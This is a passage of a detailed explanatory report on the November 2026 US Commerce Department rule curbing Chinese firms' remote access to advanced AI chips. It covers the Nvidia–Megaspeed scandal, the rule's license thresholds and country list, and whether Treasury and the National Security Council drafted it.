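# Who wrote the November 2026 US rule on remote access to AI chips, and how the Trump administration was divided over chip sales abroad

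## What happened in November 2026, and which officials and offices were involved?

In mid-November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American AI chips in data centers outside China. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces rules of this kind, but in the press release announcing this one, BIS (2026) described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the White House body that advises the president on security.

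Four days before the announcement, Jensen Huang, co-founder and chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had resigned after press reports about his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. US authorities suspect Megaspeed of helping Chinese firms obtain Nvidia chips despite US restrictions. By the time of the announcement, members of President Donald Trump's cabinet were already arguing publicly about why the government had not acted against Megaspeed sooner.

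### AI chips, rented computing and export controls

An advanced AI chip is a processor that can carry out a very large number of calculations at the same time. AI developers need such chips because an AI model is essentially billions of adjustable numbers. To train one, developers run enormous quantities of data through it and correct the numbers a little after each pass, which can take thousands of linked chips weeks or months. Answering users' questions afterward also requires chips. Nvidia designs most of the processors used for this work, and The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026) described them as a strategic prize in the race between the United States and China.

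The US government tries to keep the best AI chips out of Chinese hands through export controls, which are legal limits on sending goods, software or technology abroad. It usually enforces them by requiring a license. The controls are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), a notice on another matter from the same month, summarizes what the act lets the agency regulate: exports, reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers inside a foreign country. These mostly involve a physical item moving or changing hands.

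Remote access lets a Chinese company use advanced chips without owning them or bringing them into China. Suppose a company in Shenzhen wants to use ten thousand of these chips. A seller needs a license to ship them to Shenzhen, which the US government may refuse. If the seller ships them to a data center in Malaysia instead, the export is subject to the requirements for Malaysia. The company in Shenzhen can then rent the chips, send its data and programs over the internet, train its model there, and download the finished model.

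Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, introduced a bill in 2025 to extend the controls to remote access. He told Congress that "physical export controls" do not cover cloud computing and that this gap gave China "a real tool to sidestep" American restrictions, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). BIS similarly wrote in its press release that advances in cloud computing had made it easier to use American computing power from a distance, and that the rule would bring the treatment of remote access closer to the existing controls on physical shipment.

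Renting chips differs from diversion, which means moving controlled goods to a buyer or country that isn't allowed to have them, often through intermediaries. Diversion is illegal, whereas a Chinese firm that rented time on chips in Malaysia could be using a gap in the law that Congress and Commerce had left open. Coverage of Megaspeed mixes the two because the company has been linked to both. ABC News reported that it supplies computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia and that it is suspected of diverting chips to China. The November rule addresses both problems. It requires a license for chips bound for data centers that provide significant computing to Chinese-headquartered companies, and another for shipments to five countries where the government sees a high risk of diversion.

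The ban on direct sales to China was also incomplete when the rule appeared. The most advanced chips remained off limits, but in January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applications to export certain semiconductors to China.

The November measure is an interim final rule, a regulation that takes effect before the public has commented on it and that the agency may revise afterward. BIS dated its press release Sunday, 15 November, while news organizations reported the release on Monday the 16th. ABC News wrote that the rule took effect immediately, but the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives more exact dates: BIS filed the text for public inspection on 16 November, and the rule took effect when it was published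 on 19 November.

In its press release, BIS wrote of "super intelligence (SI)" chips and servers and never used the words "artificial intelligence". "Super intelligence" has been the Trump administration's official name for all artificial intelligence since September 2026. An executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to adopt the term without changing the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human, but in the press release the term refers to the chips and servers behind present-day AI.

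### The offices and the people

BIS is part of the Commerce Department, which otherwise mostly promotes American business. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has been close to Trump for three decades and helped lead his presidential transition. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, reports to Lutnick. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the Massachusetts Democrat who is due to chair the Senate Banking Committee, has demanded that both men explain why loopholes in the chip controls stayed open.

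Apart from licensing rules, BIS's best-known instrument is the Entity List, a list of foreign companies and organizations to which nobody may send controlled American goods without a license. A listing applies to one named company, while a rule on remote access applies to any data center that fits its terms, whoever owns it. The 2018 act authorizes the list for foreign parties that the government has determined threaten national security and foreign policy. In September 2025 BIS published a rule extending the restrictions to unlisted affiliates of certain listed entities, but suspended it two months later. On 9 November 2026, a week before the remote-access rule came out, BIS prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027.

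Megaspeed was not on the Entity List when the scandal broke, and the question of who was responsible drew in the Treasury Department, which administers financial sanctions but does not issue export controls. *Trump's inner circle throws Howard Lutnick under the bus* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 13 November that Treasury, the State Department, the War Department (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and the US Trade Representative had for months all favored adding Megaspeed to the list. "Commerce BIS has the pen," he said, and referred further questions to Commerce. According to press accounts, Bessent had already confronted Lutnick over the matter at the White House, but a Commerce spokesperson denied it.

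The National Security Council (NSC) coordinates the departments on security and foreign policy. Marco Rubio runs it as National Security Adviser and is also Secretary of State. He therefore leads one of the two bodies that Commerce said wrote the rule, and one of the departments that, by Bessent's account, wanted Megaspeed listed. These roles nominally place him on the side of tighter controls, but they are not evidence that he drafted any of the rule himself.

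### The Nvidia and Megaspeed affair

Jensen Huang had influenced export policy well before November. He had lobbied Washington to loosen the limits on selling Nvidia's chips to China, had close ties to Trump, and in January 2026 won the president's approval to sell the H200 chip there, according to the Associated Press's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026). The scandal therefore raised doubts about decisions for which he had been the leading outside advocate.

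He has publicly admitted only to being unfaithful to his wife. He did so in NVIDIA's *A Message to Our Company*, an email to employees dated 8 November, in which he also apologized to his family and colleagues. He did not name Megaspeed or Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive at the center of the reports. (The two Huangs are not related.) On the national security concerns, he wrote only that he supported the board's investigation and would cooperate with it.

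The evidence that Jensen Huang acknowledged a relationship with Alice Huang is secondhand. Trump said on 8 November that Jensen Huang had told him he had no idea that the Chinese woman with whom he had an affair was a spy. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), relaying The Hill, stated that Jensen Huang had acknowledged the affair with her, and *Who Is Alice Huang?* (2026), relaying The New York Times, stated that he had done so to Nvidia's board. Neither page is a strong source, but both agree with Trump's version, and the reports of the relationship preceded Jensen Huang's departure by two weeks.

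He resigned on 12 November and gave up his board seat. The New York Times had reported the day before that he also had an affair with a Nvidia executive who reported to him. The board met that same day to consider removing him, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive.

In late October The New York Times reported that US intelligence agencies had discovered Jensen Huang's close relationship with Alice Huang and had determined that she was feeding information directly to Beijing. No agency has published the evidence behind this allegation. The Chinese government denies that she is a spy and that it tried to ensnare Jensen Huang, and Nvidia said it had "no reason to believe" that national security or company secrets had been compromised. As of 9 November, *Who Is Alice Huang?* noted no report of public charges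 against her and no public response from her.

A separate allegation, which does not depend on anyone's private life, is that Megaspeed helped move restricted Nvidia chips into China. Reuters put the company's purchases of advanced Nvidia chips at more than $4.8 billion since June 2024, a figure that Mollman repeats. According to Singapore corporate records, Megaspeed's revenue rose from nothing in 2023 to over $294 million in 2024, and its total assets grew roughly ninety-fold in a year to almost $3 billion. These figures explain why the company has drawn attention, but they do not show whether the allegation is true, because a legitimate data center business might also grow this quickly in an AI boom. Megaspeed said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" of illicit exports to China. On 12 November 2026 it added that it had hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive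 census" of its chips, and that it was cooperating with BIS.

Several investigations are open:

- Nvidia's independent directors are examining whether a foreign intelligence effort targeted Jensen Huang. NVIDIA announced that they had retained Joon H. Kim, a former acting US attorney in New York, to lead the work.
- The FBI is investigating as well, according to Trump, who announced this on 8 November.
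- The Justice Department leads a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, which grew out of an earlier Commerce inquiry.
- Singapore has investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations about servers that passed through the country to Malaysia. Its police found insufficient evidence of Megaspeed-related offenses by Alice Huang, but the authorities barred her from re-entering Singapore for giving police inaccurate information, The Straits Times reported.

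Late on 16 November, the day the rule became public, Commerce and Justice issued a joint statement on the history of the American inquiry into Megaspeed, which bears on the later quarrel over who was slow to act. By their account, Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list, and Commerce agents, working with Singapore's police, inspected Megaspeed's sites and interviewed Alice Huang. Justice then took over the lead. Commerce was under attack and had an obvious interest in publishing this chronology, though Justice issued it jointly. The chronology supports the claim that Commerce had investigated Megaspeed seriously, but it also means that the department had known of the suspicions for about two years without placing the company on the Entity List.

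CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* tied the rule to these events, reporting that Jensen Huang's exit had heightened concern about Chinese firms renting Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. The scandal can explain when the rule was released, but Lawler's bill from the previous year shows that the problem was older.

### Chronology, November 2026

- **Around 5 November:** Bessent confronts Lutnick over Megaspeed at the White House, according to press reports that Commerce denies.
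- **8 November:** Jensen Huang admits infidelity in an email to staff; Nvidia's board opens an investigation, and Trump announces one by the FBI.
- **9 November:** BIS extends its suspension of the rule on affiliates of listed companies.
- **11 November:** Nvidia's board meets to consider Jensen Huang's future.
- **12 November:** Jensen Huang resigns; Reuters reports that White House officials are discussing whether to push Lutnick out.
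- **13 November:** Bessent says on CNBC that other departments had wanted Megaspeed listed for months.
- **15 November:** BIS puts this date on its press release naming Treasury and the NSC as the rule's authors.
- **16 November:** BIS files the rule for public inspection; Trump leaves for Asia, where he expects to meet the Chinese leader Xi Jinping.
- **19 November:** The rule takes effect; Trump gives a speech against regulation that would "stifle" AI.

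## What does the rule require, and who decides under it?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the formal text of the November rule, amends ten parts of the Export Administration Regulations, the rules BIS uses to control exports. It sets two license requirements, one for chips going to data centers with Chinese customers and one for shipments to five countries. It also narrows the conditions under which foreign factories may make advanced chips for other companies, and formally removes the AI diffusion rule, the Biden administration's plan for worldwide licensing, which BIS had never enforced.

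### Chips for data centers with Chinese customers

Before November 2026, US law treated buying chips and renting them differently. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a license to supply advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, or to its subsidiaries, anywhere outside the United States. BIS repeated this requirement in guidance of 31 May 2026, as Tolomia reported in *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (2026). But BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that its regulations did not cover providing computing power over a network, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore could not buy a thousand Nvidia chips unless the seller had a license, but it could rent them from a nearby operator.

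The new § 744.24 narrows this gap without declaring that a rental is an export. The license requirement still applies to a movement of chips, but whether that movement needs a license now depends on who will use the computing power afterward. The shipper needs one if it has "knowledge" that the chips are going to a data center that will provide a significant volume of computing, directly or indirectly, to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or Country Group D:5. That group is the regulations' list of countries under a US arms embargo. It includes China, and US export controls count Hong Kong as part of China.

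The rule concerns customers headquartered in arms-embargoed nations, while the data center can be in Malaysia, Japan or Norway. Some early coverage got this wrong, including the summary line of Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), which placed the data centers themselves in the embargoed nations. The duty to get a license falls on whoever ships or transfers the chips and, in some cases, on the data center's owner or operator, rather than on the Chinese customer.

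"Knowledge" in export control law includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot protect itself by not asking. The rule calls for exporters, data centers and foundries (factories that make chips to other companies' designs) to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. This inquiry covers more than the license test. A Singapore start-up with a large Chinese shareholder may have neither its headquarters nor its ultimate parent in China, but the seller has to examine the shareholding to find that out.

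The provision covers the chips, servers that contain them, and related software and technology. It excludes high-bandwidth memory, which BIS controls separately. Foreign-made products are often exempt from American export rules if they contain little enough US-made content, but Morrison Foerster notes that this exemption does not apply here. American chips built into a Taiwanese server are therefore still covered.

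### How much computing is "significant"?

The rule sets the threshold at an aggregate "total processing performance" (TPP) of 12,000,000. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it is working on. Nvidia's H200 performs just under 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is just under 16,000, and it takes roughly 750 H200s to reach the threshold. That is a large installation for an ordinary business, but a company training a leading AI model may use tens of thousands of chips.

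The count covers a single data center or several "linked" ones, meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Without this clause, an operator could have put 700 chips in each of ten buildings, connected them, and stayed under the limit at each. A Chinese company might still rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators, but it would have trouble training one large model that way. The chips have to exchange data constantly during training, and connecting the sites could turn them into linked data centers. Running a finished model to answer users' questions is easier to spread across sites. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the chip research firm SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to move training back to China and run their models abroad.

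The rule is less clear about how an operator should count several small Chinese tenants. Its introduction refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in another to "companies". An operator with two unrelated Chinese tenants, each renting 400 H200s, would be wise to ask BIS before assuming that it is below the threshold. Morrison Foerster advises companies to submit public comments on the threshold and the method of adding up sites.

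The rule excludes only one use from the license requirement, "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops use to choose which products to display and social media companies use to choose posts. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security as advanced models, which it fears could help an adversary develop weapons, conduct cyber-espionage or spread disinformation. The exclusion matters commercially because China's largest internet companies run enormous recommender systems. It is also difficult to police, because chips used to rank videos can be switched to training a language model.

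### Data centers that already have their chips

The rule covers chips that have already arrived, because a control on shipments would do little about them. If a data center starts providing significant computing to Chinese-headquartered companies after receiving its chips, that change of use requires a license. The owner, operator or other party making the transfer must obtain the license, even if it had no role in the original sale.

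Data centers that were already serving such customers before 19 November have 90 days to obtain a license to continue. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions", meaning they risk losing access to more American chips. This penalty could be severe for an operator that has to replace its hardware every few years, but it is weaker for one that plans to run its present chips until they wear out.

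The rule also includes assertions about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were lawful. Morrison Foerster calls these assertions "significant but contestable". An operator accused of past violations could point to the advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014.

BIS will review applications under § 744.24 "on a case-by-case basis", so neither approval nor refusal is the default, and the agency has committed to very little. When BIS adopted case-by-case review in January 2026 for direct sales of H200-class chips to China, it published detailed conditions in the Federal Register. For example, shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half the volume shipped to customers in the United States for use there, and the recipient had to screen out unauthorized remote users. A Chinese company that wants H200s may therefore be able to buy or rent them, with BIS reviewing both case by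 case.

### Five more countries, and the exclusion for American companies

The second provision requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. The requirement applies regardless of whether the seller knows of a Chinese customer. BIS justifies the list by citing an "unacceptable risk of diversion" in these countries. Chips sent to a Singapore-based buyer such as Megaspeed would now need a license whether or not investigators ever traced its chips to China.

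The exclusion for American companies applies to this second provision. A shipment to one of the five countries needs no country-based license if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, but the party that exports, reexports or transfers the chips must report the transaction. Whatever its security rationale, the exclusion gives the large American cloud companies a considerable commercial advantage, because they can keep building in Malaysia while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for the US government's permission for each purchase.

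The country requirement seems to have had the quickest effect. By early December, SemiAnalysis had reported that Nvidia told its partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, presumably the four on the list, and that banks had paused related loans. According to AIAIAI.FYI's summary, SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule.

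Alongside the new list, the rule restores older license requirements for countries in groups D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology concerns) and D:5. The AI diffusion rule had replaced those requirements with a worldwide one. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, but it did not repeal it, so companies spent eighteen months unsure which parts still applied. For them, the restoration mainly clarifies which requirements are in force.

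### A hypothetical case

Suppose a Malaysian company orders 1,000 chips for a data center near Kuala Lumpur. Each chip has a TPP of 16,000, about the same as an H200. The company has agreed to rent 800 of the chips to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese AI developer, and the seller knows this. Those 800 chips total 12,800,000 TPP, which is over the threshold.

The table covers four cases at the same site. The operator is either Malaysian or headquartered in the United States, and the tenant is either Chinese or a Malaysian bank with no Chinese parent.

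| Operator in Malaysia | Tenant of 800 chips | License because of the country? | License because of the tenant? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian | Chinese company's subsidiary | Yes | Yes | License needed |
| US-headquartered | Chinese company's subsidiary | No, if the exporter reports the shipment | Yes | License needed |
| US-headquartered | Malaysian bank | No, if the exporter reports the shipment | No | No license needed |
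| Malaysian | Malaysian bank | Yes | No | License needed |

The American operator's nationality does not help it in the second case, because its exclusion removes only the country-based requirement. The subsidiary's Singapore address does not help either, because the test applies to its ultimate parent, which is in China.

Small changes in the facts can reverse the second result. If the American operator rents the Chinese subsidiary 700 chips instead of 800, the total falls to 11,200,000 TPP and no license is needed, provided that the site is not linked to others serving Chinese-headquartered companies. The operator also needs no license if the subsidiary rents all 800 chips but uses them only to recommend products in an online shop. But if the operator first rents to the bank and switches to the Chinese AI developer a year later, the switch requires a license even though the chips stay in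 the same building.

### Chip designers and foundries

A Chinese company could avoid Nvidia by designing its own AI chip and paying a foundry in a third country to make it. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded by presuming that certain advanced chips exported by a foundry or packaging company are restricted data-center chips unless the company overcomes the presumption. BIS (2026) explained in an April notice that there were three ways to do so. In the same notice, BIS gave chip designers until 31 December 2026 to apply for "approved" status and allowed applicants to count as "authorized" designers for 180 days after that.

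The November rule gives foundries and packagers fewer options when their customers are neither approved nor authorized. The remaining options depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is located. The rule singles out designers in places where AI chips already require a license, so a foundry will find it harder to treat a Chinese designer's advanced chip as an ordinary product and ship it without asking BIS.

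### Dates and deadlines

In its press release, dated Sunday, 15 November, BIS wrote that it had released the rule "today", but the other evidence points to Monday the 16th, when it filed the text. The rule's docket number, 261116-0005, appears to contain the Monday's date. A statement of 16 November from the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), also has Commerce issuing the rule "today". Officials may have prepared or circulated the press release on the Sunday, but no legal deadline depends on it. The waiting periods run from publication on 19 November, when the rule took effect:

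- **21 December 2026:** Qualifying shipments that were already on their way on 19 November must arrive by this date to avoid the new requirements. Morrison Foerster describes a conditional grace period of 30 days, which would end on a Saturday. AIAIAI.FYI gives the following Monday as the deadline, citing Nanos, Patel and Sherman's *No Red Flags* (2026), an analysis for SemiAnalysis.
- **19 January 2027:** The public comment period closes.
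- **17 February 2027:** Data centers that were already providing significant computing to Chinese-headquartered companies must have a license or stop.

### What Commerce still decides

The press release credits Treasury and the National Security Council with drafting the rule, but Commerce now makes most of the decisions under it. The rule specifies who must apply for a license but not who will get one. BIS could approve or refuse nearly every application from data centers with Chinese tenants and still comply with the rule.

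Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick can also add countries to the list of five, but he must first consult either the Secretary of State or the National Security Adviser. As of November 2026, Marco Rubio holds both jobs, so Lutnick must consult him either way. The duty to consult does not give Rubio a veto, and he cannot add a country himself. The provision gives the Treasury Secretary no role.

Commerce also has discretion over penalties. The rule commits the department to watching for countries that "tolerate evasion", and lists import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower standing in the US export control system as possible consequences. Companies and individuals could face temporary export bans or be placed on the Entity List. Commerce "will consider" these penalties rather than impose them automatically, so officials must decide in each case whether a government has been tolerating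 evasion and whether acting on it is worth a diplomatic dispute with a country such as Singapore.

The rule is an interim final rule, so it can still change. Comments go to BIS, and both officials the rule lists for questions are BIS directors. If chipmakers argue that 12,000,000 TPP is too low, or security analysts argue that the exclusion for recommender systems is too generous, BIS will be the first to weigh their arguments. The White House can still intervene, as it evidently did in November. But to control the policy from day to day, Treasury or the National Security Council would have to keep intervening in individual applications at the Commerce Department, whose handling of Megaspeed the Treasury Secretary had just criticized on television.

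## Did Treasury and the National Security Council write the rule?

The only direct evidence that Treasury and the National Security Council (NSC) wrote the November rule is one clause in the first sentence of a press release, where BIS announced an interim final rule "written by and at the direction of" those two bodies. In the rest of the release, BIS explained why the government wanted the rule and did not mention again who wrote it.

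The clause makes two claims. "Written by" means that people at Treasury and the NSC, rather than at BIS, chose the words. "At the direction of" means that those two bodies told Commerce to issue the rule. Either could be true without the other, because a president can order BIS to make a rule and leave the wording to its staff, and BIS can ask specialists elsewhere to draft a passage that nobody ordered.

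The claim that Treasury and the NSC directed Commerce to issue the rule is the stranger of the two. Treasury and Commerce are departments of equal rank, so Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent cannot give orders to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The NSC advises the president, and its staff can pass on a presidential decision but cannot make one. If Trump had decided that Commerce must issue the rule, BIS would normally have credited him, but its release named no one. "Direction" may just mean that Treasury and the NSC pressed for the rule until the White House sided with them.

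BIS usually promotes its policies more when it announces them. Its May 2025 announcement that it would rescind the AI diffusion rule included a statement by Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler praising the administration's approach and attacking Biden's. The November release has no such statement. It also has "Department of Treasury" instead of "Department of the Treasury", which is a very small hint that nobody at Treasury edited the sentence.

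### How the government normally makes an export rule

Export rules come from Commerce because Congress arranged it that way. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 tells the president to control exports of sensitive civilian technology and has the Secretary of Commerce do so on the president's behalf. The Secretary must consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy, and the heads of other agencies "as appropriate". A rule then usually goes through these steps:

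1. BIS identifies its legal authority. In its 9 November notice on affiliates of listed companies, for example, BIS cited section 1753 of the act, the general power to regulate exports, and section 1754, which also allows any other lawful action needed to carry out the act.
2. BIS staff draft the text. Regulatory specialists fit it into the existing regulations, and technical staff work out definitions and thresholds. The two officials whom BIS listed for questions about the November rule head divisions that do this kind of work, one for regulatory policy and one for AI, computers and telecommunications.
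3. BIS consults State, Defense and Energy. Other departments, including Treasury, may comment too. If they disagree, more senior officials take up the dispute, and the NSC can bring them together.
4. The under secretary approves the text, as does the Secretary of Commerce if the rule is important enough.
5. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which is part of the president's own staff, reviews rules that count as "significant" under Executive Order 12866 of 1993. It also sends them to other interested agencies for comment. The 9 November notice did not count as significant.
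6. A senior BIS official signs the rule, and BIS files it with the Office of the Federal Register, which publishes it. Kessler signed the 9 November notice. BIS had filed it on the afternoon of 5 November, four days before publication.

Most federal agencies must also publish a proposal and consider public comments before a rule takes effect. The 2018 act exempts the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from this requirement, and Johnson reports that Commerce relied on the exemption in November. Citing the American Action Forum, a policy research group, he adds that agencies often reserve interim final rules for emergencies. But BIS uses them more freely. It issued *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* as an interim final rule in September 2025, so the label is weak evidence that the November rule was an emergency measure.

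OMB review could eventually help settle who wrote the rule. After an agency issues a significant rule, the 1993 order requires it to make public the draft it sent to OMB and identify the substantive changes made after that. If BIS sent the November rule through this review, the file should show how complete the text was when it left Commerce and how much officials changed it during the review, but not necessarily who wrote the first version.

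### What Treasury and the NSC are allowed to do

Neither Treasury nor the National Security Council can issue an export control rule. Treasury's formal role is to advise Commerce when consulted. It also takes part "where appropriate" in the End-User Review Committee, the interagency group that decides who goes on the Entity List. Commerce chairs the committee, State, Defense and Energy are regular members, and a majority can add a company to the list.

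*Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Bessent was talking about putting Megaspeed on the Entity List when he said on 13 November that Commerce "has the pen". He was not describing the remote-access rule, so the remark does not contradict the BIS press release dated two days later. But it does show that Bessent saw Commerce as the department that writes and issues export controls, whatever other departments wanted.

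Treasury has people who could draft such a rule. Since January 2025 it has run a program that restricts American investment in Chinese companies working on advanced chips, AI and quantum computing. To write the regulations for that program, Treasury's lawyers had to define advanced chips, set computing thresholds for AI models and decide when a company counts as Chinese. The remote-access rule raises similar problems. But fitting the answers into the Export Administration Regulations is more specialized work, and BIS has by far the most experience with it.

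Bessent, as Treasury Secretary, is a member of the NSC by law, while Lutnick, as Commerce Secretary, attends only if the president includes him. Treasury and NSC staff could therefore have worked on the rule as one group within the NSC. Marco Rubio had a second way to take part through the State Department, which Commerce has to consult on export controls.

Help from outside an agency does not normally make its rule invalid, as long as the official with the authority to issue the rule made the decision to issue it. In *United States Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), the federal appeals court in Washington held that an agency may take outside advice if it makes the final decision itself, but cannot hand its decisions to an outside body without permission from Congress. That case concerned state regulators, whereas Treasury and the NSC belong to the same executive branch as Commerce, and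 the 2018 act expects Commerce to consult other agencies. A challenge to the November rule on these grounds would therefore probably be harder to win.

The company also could not rely on most of the ordinary law on court review of federal agencies, because the act exempts decisions made under it. It would need a narrower argument, such as that Commerce exceeded its powers by giving up its decision altogether. The press release would be its best evidence. The government could reply that Lutnick made some of the rule's decisions himself. Johnson, for example, attributes to him the finding that the five countries it singles out present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion.

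### Clues in the rule itself

On the first page of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security identifies itself as the responsible agency and Commerce as its department. It writes in the summary that the Department of Commerce "is establishing new rules". The heading, summary and opening explanation do not mention Treasury. They mention the National Security Adviser only as someone Lutnick may consult before adding countries to the list of five.

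BIS normally issues rules in its own name. It did so in January 2026, when it changed the license policy for H200-class chips, and its affiliates rule of September 2025 begins with BIS amending the regulations. It does this even when a rule puts into effect a decision by several departments. The summary of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) describes BIS as adding 32 entities, although the interagency committee makes such decisions. The press release for the November rule is unusual, but Treasury's absence from the rule's opening is normal and doesn't indicate how much of the rule Treasury drafted.

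The rule's contents are more informative. The 132-page rule combines several measures, and at least two of them, the removal of the diffusion rule and the changes for foreign foundries, continue work that BIS began in 2025. Treasury or NSC staff probably did not draft these parts from scratch, because BIS had the earlier text and the people who understood it.

The remote-access and five-country provisions are more likely to have been written outside BIS. The remote-access provision departs from the position on cloud computing that BIS had held since 2009, and a change of this kind often starts with pressure from outside the agency. The five-country provision has an odd consultation clause. The 2018 act requires Commerce to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy, but for adding countries, the November rule instead names the Secretary of State or the National Security Adviser.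 NSC staff would have had an obvious reason to include their own chief, although BIS could also have done so to satisfy them.

Other features of the rule make it less likely that Treasury controlled the drafting. Bessent was complaining that Commerce had not acted, yet the rule lets Commerce decide license applications case by case and gives the Treasury Secretary no part in adding countries. A Treasury official who distrusted Commerce could have proposed a presumption that BIS would refuse licenses to data centers serving Chinese companies. The 2018 act may explain some of this, because it gives Commerce the powers, but it would have allowed a stricter standard for licenses.

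The docket numbers are weak evidence either way. BIS's docket numbers appear to begin with a date, perhaps the day a text enters the last stage of clearance. By that measure, the affiliates rule took more than four months to reach publication and the 9 November notice took about two weeks. The November rule took three days, but so did the January 2026 rule on H200-class chips, so the speed does not by itself show that Commerce passed on a finished text from elsewhere.

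### The drafting record from August to November 2026

Work on the rule began well before the Nvidia scandal. In August 2026, the technology news site The Information reported in *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* that a small group within the administration had been working on it "in recent weeks". Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia more than two months later, on 12 November.

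The August report fits more than one account of who wrote the rule. A small group could be a few BIS officials keeping a sensitive draft away from colleagues and lobbyists, a few people from Treasury and the NSC working around a reluctant Commerce Department, or a mix of both. Commerce had relevant experience, having prepared a draft on AI chip exports as recently as March 2026.

The next report, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, from about 12 November, was more specific, citing two people familiar with the process who said that Commerce was finalizing the rule. It appeared a few days before the rule's release and about a week after Bessent reportedly confronted Lutnick over Megaspeed. *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) placed the confrontation, which Commerce denies,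 in the White House Situation Room.

The report that Commerce was "finalizing" the rule suggests that its staff were still working on it in the second week of November. It makes it hard to believe that Commerce first saw the text when it was already complete, or that it only signed it. Somebody else could still have written the rule, because Commerce has to check, sign and file an export rule whoever drafts it, and a reporter could fairly call that finalizing.

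The dates also make it unlikely that Treasury and the NSC wrote the whole rule in the days after the quarrel with Lutnick became public. A 132-page rule that amends ten parts of the regulations takes longer than that to write, and the August report places the start of the work months earlier. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal, which is accurate about when it came out. The scandal may well have sped up the final stage, but it cannot have been the reason officials started writing.

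Treasury or the NSC may still have added material in the final weeks. According to Morrison Foerster, companies had generally expected some of the rule's revisions but not others, including some with major consequences for many industries. Late additions would explain the surprise, but so would ordinary secrecy at BIS.

### Has anyone confirmed the claim?

Neither Treasury, the NSC nor the White House appears to have publicly confirmed or denied that Treasury and the NSC wrote the rule. Trump came closest to addressing this on 16 November, when he acknowledged the tension between Treasury and Commerce. According to ABC News, he suggested Lutnick may have held back restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said, "I understand both sides of it." He was talking about restrictions on exports to Megaspeed, not about who drafted the new rule.

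Bessent's own remarks offer a little indirect support. *NVIDIA SCANDAL SPARKS TRUMP CABINET SPLIT*, Catalini and Rugaber's report for the Associated Press, quotes him as saying in an interview on 13 November, "My deputy has been pushing this for months." This remark, too, was about Megaspeed. It shows that a senior Treasury official was working on chip exports to China while the rule was being drafted, but it does not connect that official to the draft.

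Others have mostly attributed the rule to Commerce. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, praised it on 16 November in a statement that did not mention Treasury or the NSC, and the committee described the rule as issued by Commerce. This is only weak evidence against the press release, since members of Congress commonly attribute a rule to the agency that publishes it, whoever drafted it.

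*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, cites the press release and says that BIS acted "at the direction of" Treasury and the NSC, but it leaves out "written by", perhaps only for brevity. That wording is easier to reconcile with the normal process, in which the White House often pushes an agency to act and the agency then writes the text. It is not a second source, though, because Wiley took it from the release.

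### Three ways to read the sentence

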